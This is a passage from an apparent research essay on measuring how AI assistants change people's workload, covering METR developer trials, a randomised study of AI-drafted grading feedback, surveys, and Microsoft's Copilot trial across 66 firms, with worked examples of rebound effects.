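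| Nine | 36 | 24.6 | 32 percent |
| Eight | 32 | 23.6 | 26 percent |
| Six | 24 | 21.6 | 10 percent |

In every row, a fair coin toss assigns the tasks, and the result is correct for the tasks submitted. A larger trial would only estimate the 10 percent more precisely. Losing the developers who rely on AI most has the same effect as leaving out tasks.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. The argument holds only if developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, as they did in early 2025, but they don't need to know by how much. We don't know how much larger the true saving is, because nobody timed the tasks that developers held back. The 30 to 50 percent figure is a share of developers, and the share of tasks they held back may be much smaller.

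Some developers also left tasks unfinished if the coin ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. This is a worse problem because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable, even though a coin assigned them. Suppose each group has three tasks that take two hours by hand and one that takes ten, and AI halves every time. The average is four hours without AI and two hours with it. If the developer gives up on the ten-hour task when they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to two hours and the saving disappears. The forecasts can correct this if the developer expected the task to take ten hours, but not if they expected two and gave up when it proved much harder. In the early-2025 trial, developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and the slowdown was 21 percent among those who finished everything, so unfinished tasks did not explain the slowdown.

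METR also noticed problems it considered less serious. Some developers produced work of different quality with and without AI, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR does not appear to have repeated the design since. Its *Notes*, a list of shorter research updates, includes no new developer trial between February and mid-November 2026. In July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had made a randomised trial impossible, and instead used a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has helped with nothing else, then under a standard economic model their output has risen by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

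Kwa also adjusted for wordier code, using the early-2025 trial, in which developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI. Dividing by this figure lowers the estimated gain to about 2 times. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that researchers work the same hours as before, so it can't show whether they do.

### Where task expansion goes

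Even a task-level trial that everyone joins and finishes will not detect task expansion, because the researchers fix the list of tasks before randomly assigning each task to be done with or without the assistant. If they let developers add tasks afterwards, they could not tell whether a longer list meant more work or the same work cut into smaller pieces. But with a fixed list, the assistant cannot change the number of tasks in the study, although it can in ordinary work.

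A task list written beforehand can still include task expansion if the person writes it expecting to have the assistant for the work. The housing analyst's 20 reports take 20 hours by hand and 10 with the assistant, a saving of 50 percent. Suppose the analyst, expecting to have the assistant, also lists the tenant survey, which takes 8 hours with it and would take 40 without it. The list now takes 60 hours by hand and 18 with the assistant, a saving of 70 percent. The assistant seems to save more time because the analyst has taken on more work. With the survey included, the analyst's week falls from 40 hours to 38.

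METR suspects that the task lists in both of its trials were somewhere between these two cases, because developers chose them when AI was available but knew they might have to do without it. That makes the estimates hard to interpret, since they match neither the uplift on old tasks nor that on new ones. About half the tasks in the early-2025 trial were not formally recorded in the project before the experiment, and developers created some of them during the study. Researchers who want old tasks should therefore take them from work that people did before they had the assistant, such as last year's reports. The list will become out of date as the job changes, but the assistant's availability won't have affected which tasks are on it.

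### Other designs and what they lose

METR is considering several ways to repair its trials, including making them shorter and more intense, and possibly paying more, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI or leave tasks unfinished. This would keep the precision of the task-level design, but a few days of unusual, well-paid work can't show what happens when a manager notices that reports are finished faster and orders more of them. METR also points out that these trials will get more expensive as AI improves, because working without it will take more additional effort. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 by hand costs $300 in one group and $3,000 in the other.

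Researchers can also give everyone the same task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, were 56 percent faster. Participants can't hold back tasks in this design, but the researchers have to choose the task. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the text that AI models learn from. Each person can also do the task only once, so researchers can no longer compare the same person's work with and without the assistant.

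METR used this design again in November 2026, but changed it so that nobody had to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a newer and an older Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two assistants, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having none. Because of the eight-hour limit, it also can't show how long people choose to work.

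The remaining option is to randomise developers, so that each one uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Participants have less reason to hold back particular tasks, because tasks are no longer assigned individually. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since they risk losing AI altogether. The estimate also becomes less precise, because differences between people no longer cancel out.

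The loss of precision is large. Suppose N developers do m tasks each, half of all tasks or half of all developers get AI, and the researchers measure time on a logarithmic scale. Let s be the standard deviation between one person's tasks after allowing for the forecasts, and b the standard deviation between people. If the effect of AI is about the same for everyone, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

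- 4s² ÷ (N × m) when the coin decides for each task
- 4(b² + s² ÷ m) ÷ N when the coin decides for each developer

With 16 developers, 15 tasks each and s = 0.6, the task-level formula gives an interval of 2 to 39 percent around a slowdown of 19 percent, the same as METR's. If b is 0.4, meaning people typically differ by roughly 40 percent, randomising developers would give an interval from 22 percent faster to 81 percent slower. It would take about 120 developers to match the precision of the task-level trial. But each person would spend whole weeks either with AI or without it, so researchers could compare their total work time.

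## Detecting work that would not have been done otherwise

Comparing whole weeks can show that people with an assistant work as long as before, but not which of their tasks they would have skipped without it. Records of finished tasks can't show this either, because a chart the housing analyst would have made anyway looks the same as one made only because the assistant made charts quick.

Researchers can detect this work by sampling the occasions on which somebody could do a task, instead of the tasks they did. For example, every report is an occasion to add charts. Suppose the charity gives the analyst the assistant for ten randomly chosen reports and withholds it for ten others. The analyst adds charts to two reports without the assistant, spending 30 minutes on each, and to six with it, spending 15 minutes on each. A researcher who times only finished charts will find that the assistant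 halves the time. Counting every report, including those with no charts, shows that the analyst spent 50 percent more time on charts with the assistant, 90 minutes instead of 60.

This method works only if the occasions for work arise whether or not the person has the assistant, and the person is free to let them pass. The developers in METR's trials could leave out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, but the analyst can't leave out a report the board has ordered.

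### An experiment with optional feedback

In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) used this approach in an undergraduate machine learning course in autumn 2025. Eleven teaching assistants graded the homework of 88 students. They had to mark every answer, but comments to students were optional, and in earlier years they had rarely written any.

1. A grader marks an answer and clicks a button labelled "Done Grading", which the researchers had added to the grading website.
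2. For a randomly chosen half of the answers, a draft comment appears. OpenAI's o4-mini model writes it from the question, the instructor's solution, the marking scheme and the student's answer. For the other half, the grader sees only a message without a draft.
3. The grader can send the draft, edit it, write a different comment or send nothing.
4. The grader reports whether they gave feedback. The software records the time between the click and this last step.

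For each homework, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups. One group's answers came with drafts on the first question, the other group's on the second, and so on, alternating. One person graded all the answers to a question, so the researchers could compare how the same grader handled answers to the same question with and without drafts.

| Outcome | Without a draft | With a draft | Estimated effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
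|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that got a comment | 21.7 percent | 32.5 percent | +10.8 points | 8.6 to 13.0 |
| Characters of feedback per answer | 25 | 65 | +39.8 | 33.0 to 46.6 |
| Seconds after marking, all answers | 3.83 | 14.36 | +10.55 | 2.35 to 18.76 |
| Seconds after marking, answers with a comment | 8.34 | 32.29 | +25.35 | −5.72 to 56.41 |

The last row shows what a study of only finished comments would have found. Its interval includes zero, so the researchers could have concluded only that drafts did not clearly save time. Counting every answer shows that drafts added 10.55 seconds of work per answer, with a standard error of 4.19.

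Over the 1,410 answers with drafts, that adds up to about four hours, or about 22 minutes per grader for the semester. In return, students got about 150 more comments, and the average comment grew from roughly 116 characters to 200.

The rebound effect doesn't describe this case well, because the graders did more of a task that took at least as long as before. Some other part of the task must have become easier. In interviews, graders said they often knew what was wrong with an answer but found it hard to put into words, and that a draft gave them a place to start. Mahinpei and colleagues think the drafts made it easier to start, though they did not measure effort. The drafts may also have worked as reminders, but the experiment couldn't test this because no group got a reminder or a generic template instead.

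Making feedback compulsory would have hidden the effect. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) also studied 11 teaching assistants, who each commented on one writing assignment with AI suggestions and on another without. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that the graders had to comment on every submission, so the trial could show whether AI made feedback better but not whether it led to more of it.

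### More comments or longer ones

The added 10.5 seconds could come from commenting more often, from spending longer on each comment, or from spending longer on answers that end up with no comment. Let p be the share of answers that get a comment, d the average time on an answer with a comment, and w the average time on an answer without one. The average time per answer is then

T = p × d + (1 − p) × w

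Mahinpei and colleagues report T and d. The software did not time every answer, so p has to be calculated from the timed ones. Of these, 276 of 1,234 got a comment when there was no draft, and 388 of 1,227 got one when there was a draft. The only remaining unknown is w.

| | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| p, share of timed answers with a comment | 22.4 percent | 31.6 percent |
| d, seconds on an answer with a comment | 8.34 | 32.29 |
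| w, seconds on an answer without a comment | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| T, seconds on an average answer | 3.83 | 14.36 |

To find the effect of commenting more often, we change p and hold the times d and w fixed. Using the times measured without drafts, the 9.3 additional comments per 100 answers add 0.093 × (8.34 − 2.53), or about 0.5 seconds per answer. Using the times measured with drafts, they add 0.093 × (32.29 − 6.07), or about 2.4 seconds. The two results differ for the same reason that uplift on old tasks differs from uplift on new tasks, and neither is more correct. Repeating the calculation for d and w gives the rest of the split.

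| Source of the added time | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|
| Commenting more often | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Spending longer on each comment | 5.4 to 7.6 |
| Spending longer on answers without a comment | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Total | 10.5 |

By this arithmetic, commenting more often accounts for less than a quarter of the added time. About as much comes from answers where a draft appeared and the grader sent nothing. Deciding not to use a draft takes time, which a study of only finished comments would leave out.

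The split does not establish causes, however. With drafts, graders wrote some comments that they would not have written otherwise, and those may have taken unusually long. If the drafts added no time to the comments that graders would have written anyway, each additional comment would have taken about 90 seconds, and the additional comments would account for about 8 of the 10.5 seconds. The interviews make this unlikely, because graders described proofreading and rewording drafts as a general burden, but the averages can't rule it out. The total of 10.55 seconds does not depend on such an assumption, because it comes from comparing all the answers in two randomly chosen groups.

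The absolute times are also too short. Without drafts, graders apparently produced 116 characters in about 8 seconds, which is faster than almost anyone can type. They probably wrote some comments before clicking the button that started the clock, or pasted in saved text. They learned whether there was a draft only after the click, so this should have affected both groups about equally, which makes the difference between the groups more reliable than either average.

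### Quality and the rest of the semester

Students rated the usefulness of comments written without drafts at 3.47 out of 5 and of those written with drafts at 3.48. Three experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which group each comment came from. The comments in each pair were on answers to the same question that had the same score. The experts preferred the comment written with a draft in 62 percent of pairs and the other in 4 percent, and had no preference in the rest. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the comment was more specific.

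These comparisons cover only answers that got a comment, so they give little evidence of whether the additional comments were worth writing. Graders commented on 65 percent of answers with mistakes when they had no drafts and 84 percent when they had them. On correct answers, the share with comments rose from 10 to 17 percent. Because more than three quarters of answers were correct, slightly over half of the increase came from comments on correct answers, where graders found the drafts less useful. One grader doubted that students with full marks read comments at all. Some of the added feedback may therefore have been Cadillac work, which people do only because AI has made it easy. But graders said that in 3.9 percent of cases the draft would have led them to lower the mark, and several said that drafts had pointed out errors they had missed.

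| Homework | Answers with a comment, no draft | Answers with a comment, draft | Comments that used the draft | Added seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 percent | 50.2 percent | 60 percent | 5.6 |
| 2 | 17.7 percent | 25.1 percent | 78 percent | 5.7 |
| 3 | 23.9 percent | 35.9 percent | 43 percent | 24.5 |
| 4 | 7.7 percent | 20.5 percent | 34 percent | 5.8 |

Graders wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts, but the gap between the two groups persisted. One grader said they stopped reading the drafts near the end, when they just had to finish the marking. If the course had introduced drafts for everyone from the second homework, with no control group, the share of answers with comments would have fallen from 40 to 25 percent, and the instructors might have concluded that drafts discourage feedback.

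The added time was steady at just under 6 seconds, except on the third homework. The average there has a standard error of almost 16 seconds, which suggests that a few very long timings pulled it up, as would happen if a grader left the page open during a phone call. Six seconds is probably a better estimate than 10.55 seconds of the time a draft normally adds.

The experiment also has two limits. Some graders saved drafts they liked and reused them on answers that came without a draft, which would make the measured effect too small. Like METR's task-level trials, the experiment could not show whether anyone's working week got longer.

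### Asking people what they would have done

Few employers can randomise every occasion, and some new work, such as the analyst's tenant survey, has no list of occasions to sample from. The simplest alternative is to ask people. When Anthropic asked its staff, they thought 27 percent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. They also said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, which suggests that about 16 percent of all their work was additional. If shares of work match shares of time, that is a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

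The 27 percent average is imprecise because people chose from five bands in Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, starting with 0–20 percent and 20–40 percent. If the average was calculated from the midpoints of these bands, the true average of people's estimates could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent.

The questionnaire defined additional work as work that "no one would have done" without Claude. One engineer in Anthropic's interviews normally worked on the parts of a program that users never see, but built a complex user interface with Claude's help. If a colleague would otherwise have built it, it doesn't count as additional work under this definition, even though it was new work for this engineer. Researchers measuring one person's workload should therefore ask whether *that person* would have done the task, and then, separately, whether anybody would have. The answers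 can differ widely in a company where AI lets people work outside their specialities.

Asking about whole tasks also misses extra work within a task. Some of Anthropic's respondents reported spending much more time on the kinds of work they used Claude for. Many of them blamed cleaning up Claude's code. Others said they now tested more thoroughly or kept going on tasks they would once have abandoned.

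All such answers are guesses about what people would have done without AI, and people who misjudge how much time AI saves them may well misjudge this too. The guesses are easier to trust when researchers ask about named tasks soon after people finish them, as METR did with its colleague's eight pull requests, instead of asking for a percentage of several months' work. Evidence from usage records also helps. Anthropic found that 8.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code were fixes for minor annoyances, which staff said they would normally put off. That supports the claim that Claude led to additional work, but the figure covers only one kind of added work and is a share of tasks, not hours.

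### Tracking the backlog

A second approach looks at work that people have lined up but not yet done. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Those who saved time with AI reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and mostly spent it on more research.

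A growing backlog is evidence that AI creates demand for work, but it doesn't measure work done, because the tasks in it, such as testing a hypothesis, haven't been done yet. The backlog at the end of a week is the backlog at the start, plus the tasks that arrived, minus those finished or dropped.

| | Requests that arrive | Reports finished | Backlog on Friday | Hours on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
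| Before the assistant | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| With it, and the same demand | 20 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| With it, and more demand | 45 | 40 | 17 | 20 |
| With it, and a week's holiday | 20 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The backlog grows in the last two rows, although the analyst writes twice as many reports as before in one and none in the other. It shrinks in the second row, where the analyst also writes more reports than before. To detect task expansion, researchers therefore have to record arrivals, completions and deletions separately. Software teams and help desks often have these numbers because their ticketing systems date each event. Researchers still can't tell from the dates which requests people would have made without AI.

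Scientists' backlogs are probably growing because AI speeds up thinking of hypotheses more than testing them. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. In that case the backlog may reflect a shortage of laboratory time more than anyone's working hours. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Hypotheses that are not worth testing lengthen the backlog without giving scientists more work to do.

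The survey's findings on checking relate most clearly to workload. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. The scientists estimated these shares from memory, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Without a comparison group of scientists who did not use AI, the survey can't show how many backlogs would have grown anyway.

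### Observing a workplace

Surveys can only find the kinds of added work that somebody thought to ask about, but observation can turn up others. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes eight months of research, from April to December 2025, at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The researchers watched people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal message channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

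Their Harvard Business Review article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted in full, describes three ways in which work grew more intense.

- People took on tasks that used to belong to others or that they would have put off. Product managers and designers began to write code, and engineers then had to review and finish some of it.
- Work spread into breaks. Employees wrote prompts during lunch and meetings, or sent a last one before leaving their desk so that the AI could work while they were away.
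- People kept more things going at once, for example by running several AI agents in parallel or reviving old projects, and had to switch attention among them.

The methods above would miss many of these changes. An employee who types a prompt over lunch is unlikely to list it as a task, and no one can sample such prompts in advance. The interviews also suggest where the saved time went. Employees took on the added work voluntarily, often enjoyed it and noticed only later that they had fewer breaks. Meanwhile, colleagues gradually came to expect faster work. One engineer who had hoped to work less said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

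The title of Ranganathan and Ye's article makes a much stronger claim than their evidence supports. They had no control group, so they can't show how the same employees would have worked in those eight months without AI. A young company may get busier because it wins customers, loses staff or approaches a launch, and employees who have just started using AI may attribute the extra work to it. People with something striking to say about AI may also have been more likely to be interviewed. The article gives no figures for hours worked or the number of tasks, so it can't be used to estimate the rebound. The engineer's remark is equally compatible with a rebound of 100 percent and one of 150 percent.

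Ranganathan and Ye call the work "in-progress research", and more detailed results could settle some of these points. Even a rough count of hours and tasks at the start and end of the eight months would help, and a comparison with similar employees who got their subscriptions later would help much more. For now, the study is most useful as a guide to what other researchers should measure, such as work during breaks and evenings, and who used to do each task.

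### A Monday list and a Friday count

A team with no researchers can combine these ideas in a log that takes each person a few minutes a week. On Monday morning, everyone lists the tasks they intend to do that week. On Friday, they add the tasks they did that were not on the list. For each task, they record the hours, whether they used the assistant, and what would have happened to the task without it. The charity analyst's log might look like this.

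| Task | On Monday's list? | Hours | Used the assistant? | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reports | Yes | 10 | Yes | The analyst would have written them in 20 hours |
| Meetings and casework | Yes | 17 | No | The same |
| Urgent reply to the council | No | 3 | No | The same |
| 3 more reports for the manager | No | 1.5 | Yes | Nobody would have written them |
| Draft of a tenant survey | No | 5 | Yes | Nobody would have written it |
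| Charts for the annual review | No | 2 | Yes | A designer would have made them |

The analyst worked 38.5 hours that week. Without the assistant, the week would have taken 20 + 17 + 3 = 40 hours, so the analyst saved 1.5 hours out of an expected 10, a rebound of 85 percent. The last three rows show where the other 8.5 hours went. Two of those hours went to the charts, which may have saved the designer some time, so the rebound for the whole charity could be lower.

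Not all of the analyst's 11.5 hours of unplanned work was task expansion, because the council's letter would have arrived without the assistant. Every job has some unplanned work, and the simplest way to measure it is to keep the log for a month before introducing the assistant. If a few colleagues without the assistant keep the log over the same period, the charity can also see whether unplanned work was rising for everyone.

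The Monday list can miss task expansion once analysts get used to the assistant. An analyst who has had it for six months will start to plan around it, and will list the tenant survey on Monday instead of adding it on Friday. The log would then show no unplanned work, even though task expansion had become routine. The question about what would have happened without the assistant should therefore cover every task, including the planned ones. Comparing each Monday list with those from before the assistant also helps show which kinds of task are new.

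For optional work that recurs, people can also record how often they did it. "Charts in 6 of 20 reports" takes no longer to write than "made charts", and after a few months such entries will show whether charts are becoming more common. Managers should not use the log to judge individuals, because people who expect that will limit Monday's list to work they are sure to finish and leave the lunchtime prompts off Friday's list.

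## Comparing people who have the assistant with people who do not

The charity's log depends on each analyst's guess about what would have happened without the assistant. A trial that randomises people replaces that guess with a control group. The charity draws lots once and gives the assistant to half of its analysts for six months. It does not fix a list of tasks in advance, so an analyst with the assistant can write more reports, start a tenant survey or go home early, and the comparison includes the effect of these choices.

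Suppose analysts without the assistant work 40 hours a week on average and spend 20 of them writing 20 reports. Analysts with the assistant work 37 hours: 12 on 24 reports, 5 on surveys that nobody ran before and 20 on everything else. The assistant halves the time per report, so the expected saving is 10 hours, but they save only 3, a rebound of 70 percent. Researchers can calculate this without asking anyone which tasks are new, but they need to count the whole week's hours. If they recorded only the hours spent on reports, they would find a saving of 8 hours.

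Such a trial has to run for months so that managers have time to react, and it needs many more participants than METR's task-level trials did. Few employers could supply enough people alone, so Microsoft recruited dozens of employers to test its office assistant.

### Microsoft's trial in 66 firms

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a chatbot built into Microsoft's office programs. It can summarise and draft emails in Outlook, summarise video meetings in Teams and draft text in Word. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms.

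The lottery was possible because Microsoft was selling each firm at most 300 licences, so most employees would have gone without one anyway. Each firm agreed to assign at least 50 licences by lottery and to recruit at least twice as many workers as it had licences to assign. Workers who did not get a licence kept their existing tools, and both groups could use other chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody had to give up an assistant they relied on, a requirement that drove developers away from METR's follow-up trial. A firm repeating the lottery now would struggle to find staff who don't already rely on an assistant.

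Dillon and colleagues measured work through telemetry, the time-stamped activity records that software collects automatically. Unlike the savings that users report in many company pilots, telemetry doesn't depend on memory. The records began at least four months before the first licences and continued for up to 24 weeks after each firm's lottery. The researchers used the earlier months as a baseline and compared the change in each licence holder's week with the change among control workers at the same firm. This is difference-in-differences again, but here the lottery makes it reasonable to assume that both groups would have changed alike without the assistant.

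Licence holders chose whether to use Copilot. About 90 percent tried it at least once, but the average licence holder used it in only 41 percent of the weeks. The average was 6 percent in one firm and 75 percent in another. The firm people worked for predicted their use about twice as well as how they had worked before the trial, possibly because some firms offered more training than others. A trial in a single firm could therefore have found a large effect or almost none.

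### How clicks become hours

Outlook can record when someone opens an email, but not how long they spend working on it, so the researchers used a 15-minute rule to convert clicks into hours. A session starts when a person opens an email and continues as long as they open another within 15 minutes. It ends when they leave the last email, or 15 minutes after they opened it if they left it on the screen. Weekly email time is the total length of the week's sessions.

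Suppose the housing analyst reads an email from 9:00 to 9:02, works on a spreadsheet, reads another email from 9:12 to 9:13, and returns to the spreadsheet until lunch. The session runs from 9:00 to 9:13, so the rule counts 13 minutes of email, although the analyst read for only three. If the analyst reads both emails at 9:00, the rule counts three minutes. Measured email time falls by ten minutes, but the analyst has read the same emails and spent just as long on the spreadsheet.

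Regular Copilot users gathered their email into fewer sessions. They probably gained something from having fewer interruptions, but part of the measured saving may be time they had already been spending on other work.

The estimated saving depends heavily on how email time is defined. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), used an earlier sample of 56 firms and counted only the time people spent reading emails. The average worker read emails for 3 hours a week, compared with 11.7 hours of email sessions in the larger sample. Access to Copilot cut reading time by 12 minutes a week in the earlier sample and session time by about 80 minutes a week in the larger one. Reading time is too narrow a measure because it leaves out writing replies, and session time is too broad, so the true saving probably lies between the two.

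Both measures may miss some of the time that people spend using Copilot. Licence holders opened about 7 fewer emails a week out of 158, presumably because they read summaries instead. Reading a summary in a separate chat window also takes time, but it does not involve opening an email.

### Why the saving for users fell from 3.6 hours to two

Over several revisions of their paper, Dillon and colleagues have greatly changed their estimate of Copilot's effect on people who used it, but have hardly changed their estimate of the effect of being offered a licence.

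| Version | Email time saved per week, everyone offered access | Email time saved per week, users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25 percent) |
| May 2025 | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours (31 percent) |
| Latest revision | 1.4 hours (12 percent) | About 2 hours (17 percent) |

The middle column is the intent-to-treat estimate, which comes directly from the lottery. In the May version its confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 hours. The last column requires a further step, because the lottery did not decide who became a user. Researchers assume that a licence has no effect on people who don't become users, so that users account for the whole average saving. Then

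effect on users = intent-to-treat estimate ÷ difference between the groups in the share of users

In May 2025, "user" meant someone who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after the lottery. The published estimates imply that the share of users was about 36 percentage points higher among licence holders than in the control group. Dividing 1.29 hours by 0.36 gives about 3.6 hours.

Dividing the average time saved per licence holder by the share who are regular users gives the saving per regular user only if nobody else saved time. But somebody who used Copilot in four weeks out of ten did not count as a user and may still have saved time. Suppose that of 100 licence holders, 36 are regular users who save 2.5 hours a week each, 50 are occasional users who save 0.8 hours each, and 14 never open the program. Together they save 90 + 40 = 130 hours a week, or 1.3 hours per person. Dividing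 by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours per regular user instead of the true 2.5, because the formula credits regular users with the occasional users' savings.

In the latest revision, Dillon and colleagues use a much looser definition of a Copilot user, which covers about 80 percent of licence holders. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* explains that the estimate now refers to people who used Copilot in the second half of the trial. The saving of 1.4 hours is therefore spread over many more people, which gives about two hours per user instead of 3.6. These figures of 1.4 and two hours imply that the share of people using Copilot differed by about 70 percentage points between the groups, not 80, which fits the fact that some control workers also obtained licences. The two-hour figure is more reliable than 3.6 because the new definition leaves out few occasional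 users, and the change does not suggest that Copilot became less useful.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) still uses the older figure. Its summary table lists "31% less time on email" beside the full sample of 7,137 workers, although the figure describes only regular users. An employer with 1,000 licences who applied it to every licence holder would expect to save 3,600 hours of email a week, while the trial's results imply about 1,400.

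### The same emails, meetings and documents

The May 2025 version gives the most detailed breakdown. These are its effects for everyone offered access, per person per week.

| Measure | Before the trial | Change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in email sessions | 11.65 | −1.29 | −1.66 to −0.92 |
| Email threads answered | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.33 to +0.14 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.17 |
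| Hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | −0.08 to +0.30 |
| Documents finished | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.08 |

Licence holders answered as many email conversations as before in less time, so the elasticity was close to zero, as it was for the household chores that people didn't want more of.

The result for meetings is more surprising, since people used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program. The interval rules out even a one-minute fall in weekly meeting time. One possible explanation is that Copilot made meetings more productive and people did more of their work in them, which cancelled out any saving. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but have to agree with colleagues before a meeting gets shorter. The types of meeting that people attended hardly changed, which supports this view. Licence holders did become slightly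 more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without asking anybody.

Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* reports more striking results from single companies, including a 16 percent fall in meeting time at a consulting firm. Small groups can easily differ that much by chance, so the average over all the firms is much better evidence. The smallest firm in the trial had 68 participants, and chance alone would typically make its two groups' weekly meeting time differ by about 17 percent before any adjustment for earlier habits.

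The trial is less conclusive about documents. Fewer than half of the workers used Word regularly, and the interval includes an increase of up to 10 percent in the number of documents finished. Regular Copilot users completed jointly written documents about three days sooner, but this is calendar time, counted from the first edit until people have made 90 percent of the edits. A document can be finished sooner without anyone having worked less on it.

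### What "no new tasks" rests on

In May 2025, Dillon and colleagues concluded from these results that workers had not taken on new responsibilities. The revision is more cautious, saying only that the trial detected no change in the amount or mix of people's tasks. Even this claim has a narrow basis, because the researchers could not see the contents of any email or document. If the housing analyst adds a tenant survey to a weekly report, the telemetry still records one document a week.

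The telemetry also covers only part of the week. Email sessions, Teams meetings and Word add up to about 18.5 hours for a regular Word user, or less if they read email during meetings. That total excludes spreadsheets, slides, phone calls, in-person meetings and everything in a web browser, even though Copilot also worked in Excel and PowerPoint. Ten of the 66 firms held most of their video meetings in other companies' software, so the meeting results exclude them.

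The median licence holder also had only one close colleague with Copilot, so most teams had little reason to reorganise their work, and managers had little reason to expect more from everyone. Dillon and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the sample by how many colleagues had licences, and found no significant differences. But even in the half with more licences, only 37 percent of close colleagues had one on average. A trial that gave licences to entire teams would be a better test.

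Finally, Copilot in 2023 and 2024 mostly summarised and drafted text. An agent that can carry out a whole task gives people many more opportunities to take on work they could not do before. The trial is good evidence that an early assistant did not lead people to send more email or hold more meetings, but it is weak evidence about task expansion in general, especially with 2026 tools.

### Where the email hours went

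The only direct sign of a shorter week is a drop in work outside regular hours. In the latest revision, Copilot users spent about 22 fewer minutes a week working in the measured programs outside their regular hours, which is 18 percent of the two hours they saved on email. Most of the saving therefore fell within the normal working day, when they could have used it for longer breaks or more work.

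The rebound was about 82 percent if all of that time went into other work, and zero if all of it went into breaks. The results are consistent with either. They are also consistent with a rebound above 82 percent, because people may have done more work in the evenings in programs that the researchers did not track.

Dillon and colleagues also report that licence holders gained about an hour and a half of "concentration time" a week. The measure counts any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email, whether the person spent it writing a strategy paper or having a long lunch. The gain therefore doesn't show that people used the saved time for demanding work.

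Other data from the same software could narrow this down. Microsoft's documentation for employers defines a measure called active connected hours, which adds up the half-hour blocks in which a person shows some activity, such as a meeting or a call. Microsoft also counts the hours people spend in chats and meetings after work. Researchers could compare these totals between licence holders and the control group. If connected hours stayed the same while email fell, people had filled the time with other recorded activity. If connected hours fell by as much as email did, people had stopped working earlier, taken more breaks or moved to work that leaves no record.

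The measure would still be rough, because one short call at nine in the evening would add half an hour and two hours of reading on paper would add nothing. Researchers therefore need at least one record of the working day that does not come from the office software, such as a time diary. To keep the cost down, they could collect it from a random sample of a few hundred people in each group.

### More finished work says nothing about hours

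Software companies keep better records of finished work than most offices, so researchers who study developers often measure output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this kind, which combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave some of its developers GitHub Copilot, and the researchers counted pull requests.

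Developers who used the assistant completed about 26 percent more pull requests a week. Even with thousands of participants, the confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 46 percent, because output varies so much between developers. Like the two-hour figure for email, this estimate covers only people who used the assistant, so the gain per licence was smaller.

The experiments also give some evidence on how long a trial should run. In a separate calculation based on when developers started using the assistant, pull requests rose by about 2 percent in the first three months and by about 11 percent after that. The randomised comparison was too imprecise to confirm that the effect grew over time. If it did, a trial that stopped after three months would have missed most of it.

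Output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and the experiments measured only output. If someone who used to work 40 hours a week now produces 26 percent more, they could be working much less than before, the same amount or much more.

| Hours a week with the assistant | Rise in output per hour | Rise in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 40 percent | 26 percent |
| 40 | 26 percent | 26 percent |
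| 44 | 15 percent | 26 percent |

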